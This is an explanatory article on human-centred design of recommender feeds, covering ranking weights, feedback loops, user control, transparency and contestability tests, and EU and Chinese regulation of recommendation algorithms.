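# Human-centred AI in recommender systems: what it requires and how it is evaluated

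## How recommender systems work and where the human-centred idea comes from

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually based on predictions about that person. It picks the next video on TikTok, the posts at the top of an Instagram feed, the songs in an automatic playlist and the products on a shop's front page. Human-centred AI is the principle that such software should serve the people who use it and let them steer it, understand it and dispute its suggestions. The idea draws on ergonomics, the study of human-computer interaction and early recommender research.

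### From thousands of posts to one feed

A platform can't score every post each time someone opens the app, so it first gathers a pool of candidates. X combines posts from accounts the person follows with posts that a retrieval model finds among everything else. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code X published in August 2026, the pool holds a few thousand posts, of which 50 are kept after scoring and 35 are shown. *Baseline and Incremental*, a first-hand account by Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a similar process at Instagram, where a retrieval stage is followed by two ranking stages, the last of which scores a few hundred candidates per request.

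Next, a model predicts how likely the person is to take each of several actions on each candidate. LinkedIn's baseline feed model, described in *From Features to Transformers* (2025), covers liking, commenting, sharing, voting in a poll, clicking and lingering on the post. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, by JOPR's count. Some are for unwelcome outcomes, such as muting or reporting the author, and one is for the number of seconds the person will spend looking.

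A feed needs a single order, so the system has to turn these predictions into one number. The standard way is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose a service predicts three actions for two posts. Post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a stranger's provocative remark about politics. A like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 5, and pressing "Not interested" has a weight of −10. The company then doubles the weight of a reply to 10.

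| | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of "Not interested" | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

At the lower weight, A scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30 and B scores 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.20, so the photo comes first. At the higher weight, the remark comes first, although the person and the predictions are the same. The order switches at a reply weight of about 6.7. The company could also put the photo back on top without changing the reply weight, by making the penalty for "Not interested" heavier than −20.

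So a company's aims enter the feed through the weights. Chen and colleagues report that Instagram uses an automated search to test weight settings on live traffic and tune them against a few headline metrics. The metrics they call core are sessions and daily active users, which measure how often people come back. Adding a new term to the weighted sum is a configuration change that ships within hours.

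Press coverage tends to misread published weights as exchange rates. When Twitter, as X then was, first released ranking code in 2023, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that a reply was worth 27 retweets. Antipov (2026) reported that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, under the headline *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times as valuable as a like"). The code gave a like 0.5 and a report −234, and a claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes. As JOPR explains, this is a mistake because the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to matter.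 If a viewer has a one in ten thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.023 points, about what it would gain from a five-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like.

Single weights are also hard to interpret, because only the ratios between weights affect how a weighted sum ranks posts. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code, reports that the weight on "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79. It rose relative to copying a link, whose weight stayed at 20. These are two amateurs' readings of a large codebase and may contain errors, but the arithmetic shows why a claim like "X now penalises unwanted posts more" needs a stated comparison.

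Instagram multiplies some groups of terms instead of adding them. X reduces the total for some posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75%. Further rules promote one little-seen post, spread out similar items and remove posts that fail visibility checks. The system then shows the feed and records what the person does with it.

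### Signals, profiles and the feedback loop

An engagement signal is any recorded behaviour, such as watching, liking or sharing, that the system treats as evidence of how interested a user is. An explicit signal is an action meant as feedback, such as giving a film four stars or pressing "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers interest, such as watch time. Some actions are hard to classify, such as a like, which may be a judgement of the post or a friendly gesture to its author.

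The first recommender systems asked users for ratings. Konstan and Terveen (2021), in *Human-centered recommender systems*, recall that GroupLens, a 1990s system for the Usenet discussion network, asked readers to rate articles from 1 to 5, and that the music recommender Ringo gave each newcomer a list of 125 artists to rate. GroupLens also found that the time someone spent reading an article was a good substitute for a rating. Commercial sites worried that a questionnaire would drive customers away, so they began with a generic profile and filled it in from behaviour. Recommenders still use time spent as a signal. In X's August code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, and the viewer doesn't have to press anything.

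Profiling means using stored data about a person to predict what that person will do or like. Instagram, for example, keeps each viewer's past rates of actions such as liking, saving and commenting. Chen and colleagues compared these rates with the model's predictions and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between a viewer's past like rate and the predicted chance of a like, but only 0.15 for following an account. The prediction that someone will like a post therefore largely reflects how often that person likes posts in general. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling.

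The system learns from how people respond to the posts it shows them and uses those responses to choose what to show next, which creates a feedback loop. In the earlier example, with the reply weight at 10, the political remark goes to the top and the viewer writes an angry reply. The system records the reply and raises the predicted chance of a reply to similar posts from 0.08 to, say, 0.12, so the next such post scores 1.00 instead of 0.60. Holiday photos move down the feed. Because people can only respond to posts they see, the photos get fewer likes from this viewer, and the system collects less evidence of interest in them. Whether the angry reply showed interest at all is disputed, and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's ranking treated outrage as a sign of interest.

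Experiments support parts of this loop. Konstan and Terveen describe a 2003 experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which recommendations changed how people perceived the recommended items. A wrong or manipulated recommendation can therefore spread through later ratings instead of being corrected by them. They also cite a 2018 field experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a recommender built to maximise engagement led to higher later engagement than one built to predict accurately. Neither result shows how strong the loop is on a present-day video app, but they make it hard to treat recorded behaviour as a neutral measure of people's existing tastes.

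### Human-centred design and the two axes

"Human-centred" has a settled meaning in ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the systems they use. ISO 9241-210 (2019), part of the ISO standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge from ergonomics. Usability is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The standard prefers "human" to "user" because a system also affects people who don't use it. For a feed, those would include people whose posts it ranks too low to be seen, or the family of someone who cannot stop scrolling.

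The standard has six principles. Designers should base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, and involve users throughout. User-centred evaluation should drive and refine the design, and the process should be iterative. The design should address the whole user experience, and the team should combine several disciplines. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and confirmed it as current.

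Feed engineers already iterate a great deal. Meta, for example, tests every new scoring term in a live randomised experiment. But the Instagram experiments measure what people do in the app, whereas the standard calls for evaluation from the user's perspective, with feedback from users about whether the system meets their needs. The standard's six principles also govern only how a team works, so a team could follow them all and still release a feed that its users cannot correct.

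In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, criticised the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. The levels range from the human making every decision to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the human, so each increase in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman argued that this trade-off is a product of the scale, and he put automation and human control on separate axes.

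In Shneiderman's diagram, automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. Clocks and mousetraps are at the bottom left, with little of either. Activities people want to do themselves, such as playing the piano or riding a bicycle, are at the top left. Airbags and pacemakers are at the bottom right because they must act faster than anyone could intervene. Shneiderman's examples for the top right, where both are high, are everyday devices. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, previews the picture, and lets the user tap a different focus point. A thermostat displays the current and target temperatures and automatically maintains whatever target the user sets.

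One of his examples covers all four combinations of low and high automation and control. A plain morphine drip gives a fixed dose, so it has low automation and low control. A machine that varies the dose using body sensors has more automation, but the patient still has no control, and the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation, and it needs a lockout period to prevent an overdose. The design he favours combines the trigger with sensors and machine learning, and gives patients an explanation of why the dose is limited.

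He warned against too much automation and too much human control, and the edges of the diagram mark these dangers. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of too much automation, because the manual did not mention its flight-control software and pilots had no training to override it. Too much human control lets people make fatal mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent overview of the field, still presents the diagram in these terms and stresses that the right position depends on context.

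Most feeds plausibly belong at the bottom right of Shneiderman's grid, with a lot of automation and little human control. Airbags belong there too, but for reasons that don't apply to feeds. Nobody is hurt if a feed waits for an instruction, and choosing videos to suit someone's taste is hardly the kind of well-understood, predictable task that Shneiderman was content to leave to a machine. People may open a video app precisely to avoid choosing, but a feed could still give them control the way a thermostat does, where the owner sets it once and it then runs on its own.

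Shneiderman said little about recommender systems. He counted them among applications whose mistakes are usually less serious, but warned that malicious actors can use them to sway elections or spread hatred. He suggested, without offering evidence, that better user control "could increase consumer satisfaction and limit malicious use". He also listed objective measures of control and automation as work still to do, so placing a given feed on the diagram remains a matter of judgement.

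### Bananas and bread

Recommender researchers made their own version of the argument well before 2020. Joseph Konstan and Loren Terveen, of the University of Minnesota, use the term "human-centred recommender systems" for research and practice that studies the systems, their users and the relationship between the two. They say the aim is to serve the goals of both users and the organisations that deal with them, but they say little about what should happen when those goals conflict.

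Konstan and Terveen's best-known illustration comes from the late John Riedl, a pioneer of the field, who used to say that a printed sign reading "buy bananas and bread" would be a supermarket recommender with a very high purchase rate. Both are among the most frequent purchases in American supermarkets, so most shoppers would appear to follow the advice. However, they would have bought these items anyway, and neither they nor the shop would gain much. Konstan and Terveen add that an obvious suggestion can still help new users trust that the system has understood them.

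The problem is still a live one in feed engineering. What Chen and colleagues call the baseline is the engagement that a viewer or a post would produce anyway, which is to say the bananas. They separate it from the increment, the amount by which a particular candidate exceeds the baseline, and give each its own weight:

score = Σ (weight₁ × prediction + weight₂ × increment)

Meta's engineers keep the baseline because, they argue, a habitual liker's likes are real engagement and a broadly loved post deserves reach. In live tests on six scoring terms, using the baseline and the increment together beat using either alone in 11 of 13 comparisons. Riedl would have recognised the distinction between the two, but he was asking whether the shopper benefited from the advice, and these tests measured engagement and visits. The engineers also say they make no causal claim for the increment, so it does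 not show what a person would have done without the recommendation.

Konstan and Terveen explain much of why the field came to optimise for purchase rates and similar measures. Recommender systems in the 1990s were a response to information overload, and their builders worried about users' trust, effort and incentives. The start-ups of the dot-com years then had to prove their value to retailers, who wanted to see click-through rates, conversion rates and added sales. Research on users continued during this period. When the Minnesota group changed the algorithm of its film site MovieLens to make it faster, users complained that the suggestions were no longer bold enough. In 2005 Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred a varied list to a less varied one, even when they rated the individual items in the varied list lower.

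The Netflix Prize drew research away from users' needs. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its rating predictions by 10%, measured by root mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions miss, and hundreds of researchers took part. Konstan and Terveen call the contest "a disaster out of which great things bloomed", because so many talented people worked on a problem that users hardly have. The test covered only films that people had already watched and rated. It gave as much credit for better predictions about films someone would hate as for those about their favourites, although only the top few suggestions fit on a screen. It also ignored context, such as the time of night. At the field's main conference, four of 16 papers dealt with interaction and user issues in 2007; by 2009 only two of 24 focused mainly on users. Konstan and Terveen took part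 in much of this history and their group founded one of the start-ups, so their account is not neutral, but the objections to the metric hold regardless.

A small workshop has since adopted the name. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, define such systems as ones that put human needs, values and capabilities at the core of design and operation. They distinguish these from "trustworthy" recommenders, which stress concerns such as robustness and privacy, and "responsible" ones, which stress fairness and accountability. A human-centred recommender is meant to cover both sets of concerns and also involve users in design and evaluation. The workshop, held in Sydney in 2025, drew about 40 people in person and more than 60 online, and accepted six of 14 submissions.

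*The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into human understanding, human involvement and human impact. Understanding means modelling what people intend and feel, using measures such as satisfaction and trust rather than clicks alone. Involvement means letting people express preferences and guide how the model updates. Impact covers fairness, privacy, transparency and effects on society such as echo chambers. Eight of the nine organisers work at universities or public research institutes, and the ninth works for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The programme lists topics for papers but does not set a standard against which a working feed could be tested.

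## What the principle requires: control, transparency and contestability as testable properties

Testing a recommender system requires defining failure in advance. "Users are in control" is too vague to test, because a company could cite almost any button in its settings as proof. The human-centred principle is easier to test as three properties. User control is the ability to deliberately change the recommendations, with an effect that matches the request. Transparency is accurate, understandable information about how the system makes recommendations and why it showed an item. Contestability is the ability to dispute an automated decision or inference, have it reviewed and get the result changed.

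A service can provide control, transparency or contestability without the other two. X has published its ranking weights, but users can't change them. A video app could offer a "show less" button that works without ever telling users why a video appeared.

### Control

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), who include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, define control in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* as users' ability to select what they see, choose the type and degree of personalisation, and understand the processes behind the result. They also distinguish having control from feeling in control. A button that does nothing can make people more satisfied, and people may not notice even large effects of a button that works. Satisfaction surveys can therefore overstate or understate control, so a test of control has to check whether the controls change the feed.

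People also have to be able to find the control. A fair test is to give a task, such as "stop the app recommending diet videos", to people who have never used the control, then count how many succeed and how many steps they take. A control that only one person in fifty can find would still pass a test that checks only whether it exists.

The next check is whether using the control changes the output. Suppose football makes up 20% of a person's recommendations, and two weeks after they press "show less" it makes up 12%. If the share also fell from 20% to 14% on a similar account that pressed nothing, because a tournament had ended, the button accounts for only two of the eight percentage points. Feeds also vary by chance, so a serious test needs many accounts in each group. Auditors don't always test this thoroughly. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*,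 YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after a change of settings, while Facebook's appears to have worked mainly from documents.

Even a button with a measurable effect may not do what the person asked. Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives an example. A friend is being tested for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything about it. The results are reassuring and you move on, but the feed keeps bringing the illness back. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that a request to stop this needs a clear scope and a clear duration, and that three requests which sound alike are different:

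- Reducing a topic means showing it less often. Some posts will still appear, and the system may go on adapting.
- Pausing a topic means showing none of it for a stated time, such as a month.
- Excluding a topic means showing none of it until the person says otherwise.

Reductions, pauses and exclusions each need their own test. A reduction fails if the topic appears as often as it does on a comparable account that made no request. A 30-day pause fails if the topic returns on day 20, and an exclusion fails if the topic ever returns without the user asking for it. TikTok states that its topic controls do not eliminate subjects entirely, so they offer a reduction, and it would be unfair to test them as exclusions. An interface could still reasonably fail if it left people believing they had asked for an exclusion.

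Scope is harder to define. Trattner separates the source, subject and style of coverage, because a reader may want to keep following a local newspaper while getting fewer unsolicited disaster videos. Pausing those videos should not unfollow the newspaper or hide its reports from search. Topics overlap and software will misclassify some posts, so Trattner wants the interface to show how a request was interpreted and let the person correct it. A single stray post is therefore weak evidence that an exclusion has failed. An exclusion test needs an agreed list of what counts as the topic and a tolerance for errors, both set in advance.

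The hardest requirement is that a deliberate request should outrank later behaviour. In the earlier example feed, a holiday photo competes with a provocative political remark, and a reply is weighted at 10 and "Not interested" at −10. The remark scores 0.60 and the photo 0.40. The viewer presses "Not interested" on the remark, and the system doubles its estimate of the chance that the viewer would do so on a similar post, from 0.03 to 0.06. The next such remark scores 0.10 + 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.30, which puts the photo first, and the button seems to work. A week later the viewer replies angrily to a friend's political post. The predicted chance of a reply rises from 0.08 to 0.12, and the next remark scores 0.10 + 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.70, which ranks it above the photo again.

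If a recommender system stores a user's request not to see political posts as one more signal in the ranking score, the user's replies to such posts can outweigh the request, even though the user never withdrew it. To guarantee the exclusion, the system would have to apply it outside the score, for instance by filtering out political posts before scoring, so that no number of replies could bring them back. An evaluator can distinguish the two designs with a pair of accounts. Both accounts pause the same topic, and one then opens several articles about it. If the topic returns only on that account, the system is giving behaviour priority over the instruction.

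On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that accept requests in a person's own words. Trattner reports that, according to Meta, recommendations can change within the same session and the system combines the instructions with existing signals. A large language model may therefore interpret "fewer disaster videos" correctly, while the recommender still treats the request as only one signal to weigh.

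A full reset, such as Instagram's, clears the profile, but the system then starts learning again from what the person does. This suits someone who wants a fresh start, but someone who wants to remove one mistaken interest loses the useful parts of the profile and may see the mistake return. Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, that people should be able to suspend one inferred interest while keeping the rest, and that platforms should explain how they choose recommendations afterwards. The explanation matters because the platform has to replace the removed recommendations with something else, such as followed accounts, chosen topics or popular content. These are one researcher's proposals, and Trattner notes that passing such tests would show that the controls work as promised, not that they reduce polarisation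 or improve mental health.

### Transparency

A company can disclose which kinds of information its recommender system uses, how much weight the system gives each kind, or why it recommended a particular item to a particular person. The company can disclose one of these and withhold another.

General parameters are the easiest to publish. A typical statement is that the feed depends on likes, replies and negative feedback. In the example feed, that statement stayed true when the weight of a reply rose from 5 to 10, even though the change swapped the order of the two posts. People learn little from a list that stays accurate however the company changes the ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that TikTok defined its main parameters for its auditor as "broad categories of signals", which has this weakness. A better disclosure would be specific enough to become false when the system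 changes in a way that matters, and someone with access to the code could check it.

Weights are more specific, and X's are public, but no one can work out a feed from them alone because the predictions they apply to differ from viewer to viewer. The right test is whether an outsider who has the weights, the predictions and the later adjustments can reproduce the order of a real feed. Few users would want to do this. Published weights mostly serve researchers, journalists and regulators, so they don't replace an explanation to users.

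That person is more likely to ask "why am I seeing this?" In the example, the political remark scored 0.10 for the predicted like, 0.80 for the predicted reply and −0.30 for the risk of "Not interested". An accurate answer is "because we expect you to reply". "Because you are interested in politics" might be true of the viewer but leave out the reason the post was shown. An explanation can be tested by removing the factor it gives and checking whether the item drops in the ranking. Without the reply score, the remark falls to −0.20, below the photo's 0.20, so the first answer passes.

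*Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes) describes two kinds of explanation methods. Some extract the explanation from the model that made the recommendation, while others construct a plausible justification from different data without using the model. For example, a shop might find the accurate rule "customers who bought this tent also bought this stove" and print it under a stove that the system recommended for another reason.

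Such substitutes are tempting because the real reason can be very hard to extract. Jannach and colleagues point out that the numbers inside a deep neural network have no obvious meaning. It may be impossible to say in a sentence why the network predicts a reply. If the system uses a weighted sum, the company could still report that the predicted reply decided the ranking, because that step is plain arithmetic. Companies may also want an explanation to persuade people to buy. Jannach and colleagues list persuasion and transparency as separate purposes among their nine, and an explanation can serve the first well while failing at the second.

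One of the nine is scrutability, which means letting users tell the system that it is wrong. A review of more than 200 papers on explanations found only seven that focused on it. Amazon offers a simple version, in which customers who see a "because you bought" explanation can say whether the system should keep using that purchase.

### Contestability

Contestability has the least settled meaning of the three properties. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Walsh, Leihn and colleagues, 2025) objects that regulators have made contestability mandatory while research on explainable AI has no formal definition of it, and proposes one. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier and more practical account. It reviews papers published between 2016 and 2021 and sorts their recommendations into a framework. In this account, a system is contestable if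 it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design.

Alfrink and colleagues' framework has five features and six development practices. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices are harm assessment before development, debate with the people affected, quality checks before and after release, training for users, and third-party oversight. They present the framework as preliminary, for others to test, and had in mind automated decisions that significantly affect people's lives. A misplaced video seldom has such an effect, but a demotion may well have one if it costs a creator an income.

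For one disputed decision, their material yields five steps, and a service can fail at any of them.

1. Notice. The person learns that the system made a decision and that a way to contest it exists.
2. Reason. The person gets an explanation of how the decision came about and also a justification, meaning why the organisation considers it a good decision.
3. Channel. The route for objections is clear, accessible, affordable and efficient, and the person can put an argument or add missing facts.
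4. Review. A human considers the objection, with more information than the system supplied and with the authority to change the outcome.
5. Effect. The person can obtain a new decision, a reversal or compensation for harm.

Viewers and creators need different things from these steps. A viewer's dispute is usually about an inferred interest. Jannach and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a gift and finds that the system has treated it as the buyer's own taste. Notice is a problem because many services never show people what they have inferred. Review is hardly needed. If the gift was a fishing rod, no employee knows better than the buyer whether the buyer likes fishing. The sensible remedy is the direct override that Alfrink and colleagues class as interactive control, where the viewer deletes "fishing", the deletion takes effect, and the interest stays deleted. Pressing "Not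 interested" on one fishing rod disputes only that item and may leave the inference in place.

A creator who disputes a demotion can't have the same power, since spammers would use it too. The outcome also affects other people, so this dispute needs all five steps. Notice is again the weak point because, unlike removal, demotion only reduces a post's views, and the author can't tell whether the post was penalised or just dull. A proper test would compare the platform's internal log of demotions with the notices it sent. The effect of a reversal also needs checking, because lifting a demotion from a news post three weeks later restores its status but very little of its audience.

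Human reviewers can be biased and may do worse than the software, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing the two. They also warn that contesting a decision requires an exchange of arguments with someone who can answer them, so letting people complain is not enough.

### Requirements, tests and false substitutes

The tests below require access that outsiders often lack. Anyone can run paired accounts, but only a company, its auditor or a regulator can compare a log of demotions with the notices sent.

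| Property | Requirement | Suitable test | Common false substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: finding it | People can reach the control from the feed | Set new users a task; count successes and steps | A setting that exists somewhere in a menu |
| Control: effect | The feed changes in the direction requested | Compare with similar accounts that made no request | A "thanks for your feedback" message, or a survey on feeling in control |
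| Control: scope | The change covers what the person named and spares the rest | Check the topic, followed accounts and search separately | Hiding a single post |
| Control: duration | The choice holds until its stated end | Repeat the check over weeks and after restarts and updates | A reset after which the system relearns the same interest |
| Control: priority | Later behaviour does not cancel a pause or exclusion | Pair two accounts; let one view the paused topic | A penalty that other signals can outweigh |
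| Transparency: parameters | The list names what matters most and why | Compare it with code and internal documents | Categories so broad that they are always true |
| Transparency: weights | Outsiders can see how much each factor counts | Reproduce the order of a real feed | Code without the working values |
| Transparency: one item | The stated reason put the item there | Remove that factor; see whether the item drops | A plausible label from a separate process |
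| Contestability: viewer | The person can see and delete an inferred interest | Delete one; check that it stays deleted | A "Not interested" button on each item |
| Contestability: creator | Notice, reason, channel, review and effect all work | Contest demotions known to be wrong; track reversals and later reach | An appeal form with an automatic refusal |

### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of these requirements binding. In the Council of the European Union's 2022 text of the act, Article 27 requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out the systems' main parameters in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It does not have to include numerical weights or the reason for any single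 recommendation.

If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, Article 27 also requires it to let people choose and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface that shows the ranked items. The article doesn't require a platform to offer more than one option.

Article 38 closes that gap for the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must provide at least one option that does not use profiling. The article does not require the non-profiled feed to be the default or specify how it should order posts, and neither article specifies how long a choice must last. The two provisions could reverse the traditionally passive role of users, as the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* suggests, but a switch between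 two whole feeds does not help someone who wants to keep a personalised feed and remove one topic. The articles also do not create a general right to a reset, as Trattner notes.

Article 25 bars platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidance on practices the act names, such as giving one option more prominence or repeatedly asking for a choice that someone has already made. Putting a non-profiled feed behind a pop-up that keeps reappearing could plausibly breach this rule. However, Article 25 has a large exception for practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers.

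For creators, the act follows the five steps fairly closely, but only for a narrow set of decisions. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons when a service removes or demotes content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the available remedies. Article 20 adds a free complaint procedure, open for at least six months. Platforms can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Supervision is a weaker safeguard than having a person review every case afresh.

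Article 21 then lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and charges the user nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. But the body can't impose a binding settlement, so the last step, putting the decision into effect, depends on the platform's cooperation or on a court. Platforms must publish the share of disputes in which they carried out the body's decision.

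The limit on grounds excludes many ranking decisions. X cuts the score of a post by 25% when the viewer does not follow the account that posted it. The cut is not a response to an alleged rule violation, so the post's author gets no statement of reasons and cannot complain under Article 20. The same is true for a creator whose audience halves because a company changed a ranking weight. Viewers have even less recourse. They can complain when a platform refuses to act on their report of illegal content, but these articles give them no procedure for disputing an interest that the system has inferred about them.

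Articles 20, 21, 25 and 27 exempt micro and small enterprises, meaning firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or balance sheet total, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. Article 17 has no such exemption.

### Advice on minors, and China's rules

The most detailed official account of a controllable feed is in the European Commission's advisory *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025). They describe how platforms open to minors might meet their duty under Article 28 of the DSA to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security. The guidelines recommend that platforms prioritise explicit signals, such as chosen topics, surveys and "show me less", and use implicit signals, such as viewing time, only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. Feedback should have a "swift, direct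 and lasting impact" on recommendations. Reported content should disappear from them permanently, and similar content should become less visible.

The guidelines also recommend explaining why each specific item appeared, including the signals behind it, which goes well beyond Article 27. Minors should be able to reset their feeds "completely and permanently". The meaning of "permanently" is unclear, because a platform could delete the old profile for good and still infer the same interests from later viewing. A tester would have to decide what it means before testing. The advice on non-profiled feeds is weaker. Platforms should assess whether to offer one where the law does not already require it, and whether to make it the default.

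These guidelines carry a little more weight than advice because the European Commission has declared that it will apply them in its decisions on Article 28. A platform that ignores them therefore takes a risk. However, following them does not guarantee compliance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article with final authority. The Commission encourages platforms to adopt the measures for all users, but adults can't rely on platforms doing so.

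China made some comparable measures binding in March 2022. Article 17 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), in DigiChina's translation, requires providers to offer either recommendations that do not target personal characteristics or a convenient off switch that works immediately. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. This is close to the viewer's right to dispute an inferred interest, and the DSA articles above contain no similar requirement. Other articles require providers to publicise the basic principles and main mechanisms of their recommendations and to set up complaint channels with stated response times. The rules do not exempt small firms.

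Many common apps quietly added a switch to turn off algorithmic recommendation, according to *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* ("Algorithmic recommendation can finally be turned off, in a world first for Chinese rules"), a Chinese commentary translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its author tried the switches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao. The penalties for breaking the rules are light, with fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies. The rules also require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to display information that conforms to them on front pages and in lists of trending searches. A user in China may therefore have a legal right to delete a tag but no control over what the state wants at the top of the page.

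### The objection about defaults

All of these controls require people to act, but someone who uses six apps could face dozens of settings, and many people will never open any of them. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. A company could also build excellent controls, leave a harmful feed as the default and blame its users for not changing it. Alfrink and colleagues see the same danger in appeals, which can shift the burden of correcting a system onto the individuals it has harmed. They suggest letting people talk directly with the decision-maker, allowing third parties to represent them, and publishing cases so that people with the same problem can find each other and act together.

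Trattner rightly concedes that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings, so testers should examine the default feed as carefully as the controls. But users still need controls even when the defaults are good. A better default might spare everyone a flood of medical scares, but it wouldn't account for the reassuring test results this person's friend has had.

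Controls that work badly also add to the user's effort. A user can pause a topic for a month with one action if the pause holds, but has to repeat a "Not interested" signal whenever later behaviour outweighs it and the topic returns. A test could count the actions a person needs to keep a topic away for a month. Written requests may reduce the effort further, since typing "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier than finding the right menu.

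The case is harder when the control works but the request is harmful. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse that user's request for dieting videos, if research shows that watching them leads to bad outcomes. Under the tests above, a refusal would be a failure of control. The platform might still be right to refuse, but it should then tell the user honestly what it has done and provide a way to contest it.

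## Theory: why behaviour is a disputed measure of what people want

Most people never use a feed's controls, so a recommender system has to infer what they want from what they do. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences, and what people say they want stated preferences. If behaviour is a good guide to what people want, a feed that maximises engagement already serves its users, and controls only refine it. Otherwise, engagement could keep rising while users benefit less and less from the feed.

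### The case for engagement

Engagement signals are attractive partly because they are plentiful. Every session produces data without interrupting anyone, while surveys reach a tiny fraction of users. Stray and colleagues put the difference in volume at many orders of magnitude. Behaviour also reflects changes in people's interests quickly. Someone who takes up gardening in April will watch gardening videos that month, long before they think of editing a list of interests.

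Behaviour also records choices that require people to give something up. Watching a documentary takes an hour, whereas ticking "documentaries" on a form takes a second and makes a good impression. Survey answers are subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, and they can also change with the wording of a question. A service that relied on these answers might recommend worthy programmes that people never watch. A company that overrides people's choices because it thinks they ought to want something better gives them little control over what they are shown.

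Even when people describe their interests honestly, they leave things out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommenders, compared the stated interests of 698 readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But the average overlap between the listed categories and the most-clicked ones was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. A list of interests therefore gives a limited description of what someone reads, though the comparison can't show whether reading outside the list was worth their time.

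The best practical evidence for engagement as a measure of what people want comes from platforms' own long-running experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven platforms, several of which had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. In Twitter's experiment, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. People decide whether to reopen an app the next morning while they are away from the feed, so their return is harder to dismiss as a lapse. However, the standard feeds also used many signals other than predicted engagement, so the experiments don't isolate its effect.

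Publishers and organised groups have plenty of reason to fake engagement, even if a single viewer has little, so the claim that engagement is hard to fake is only partly right. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of Facebook's most popular pages and groups for American Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

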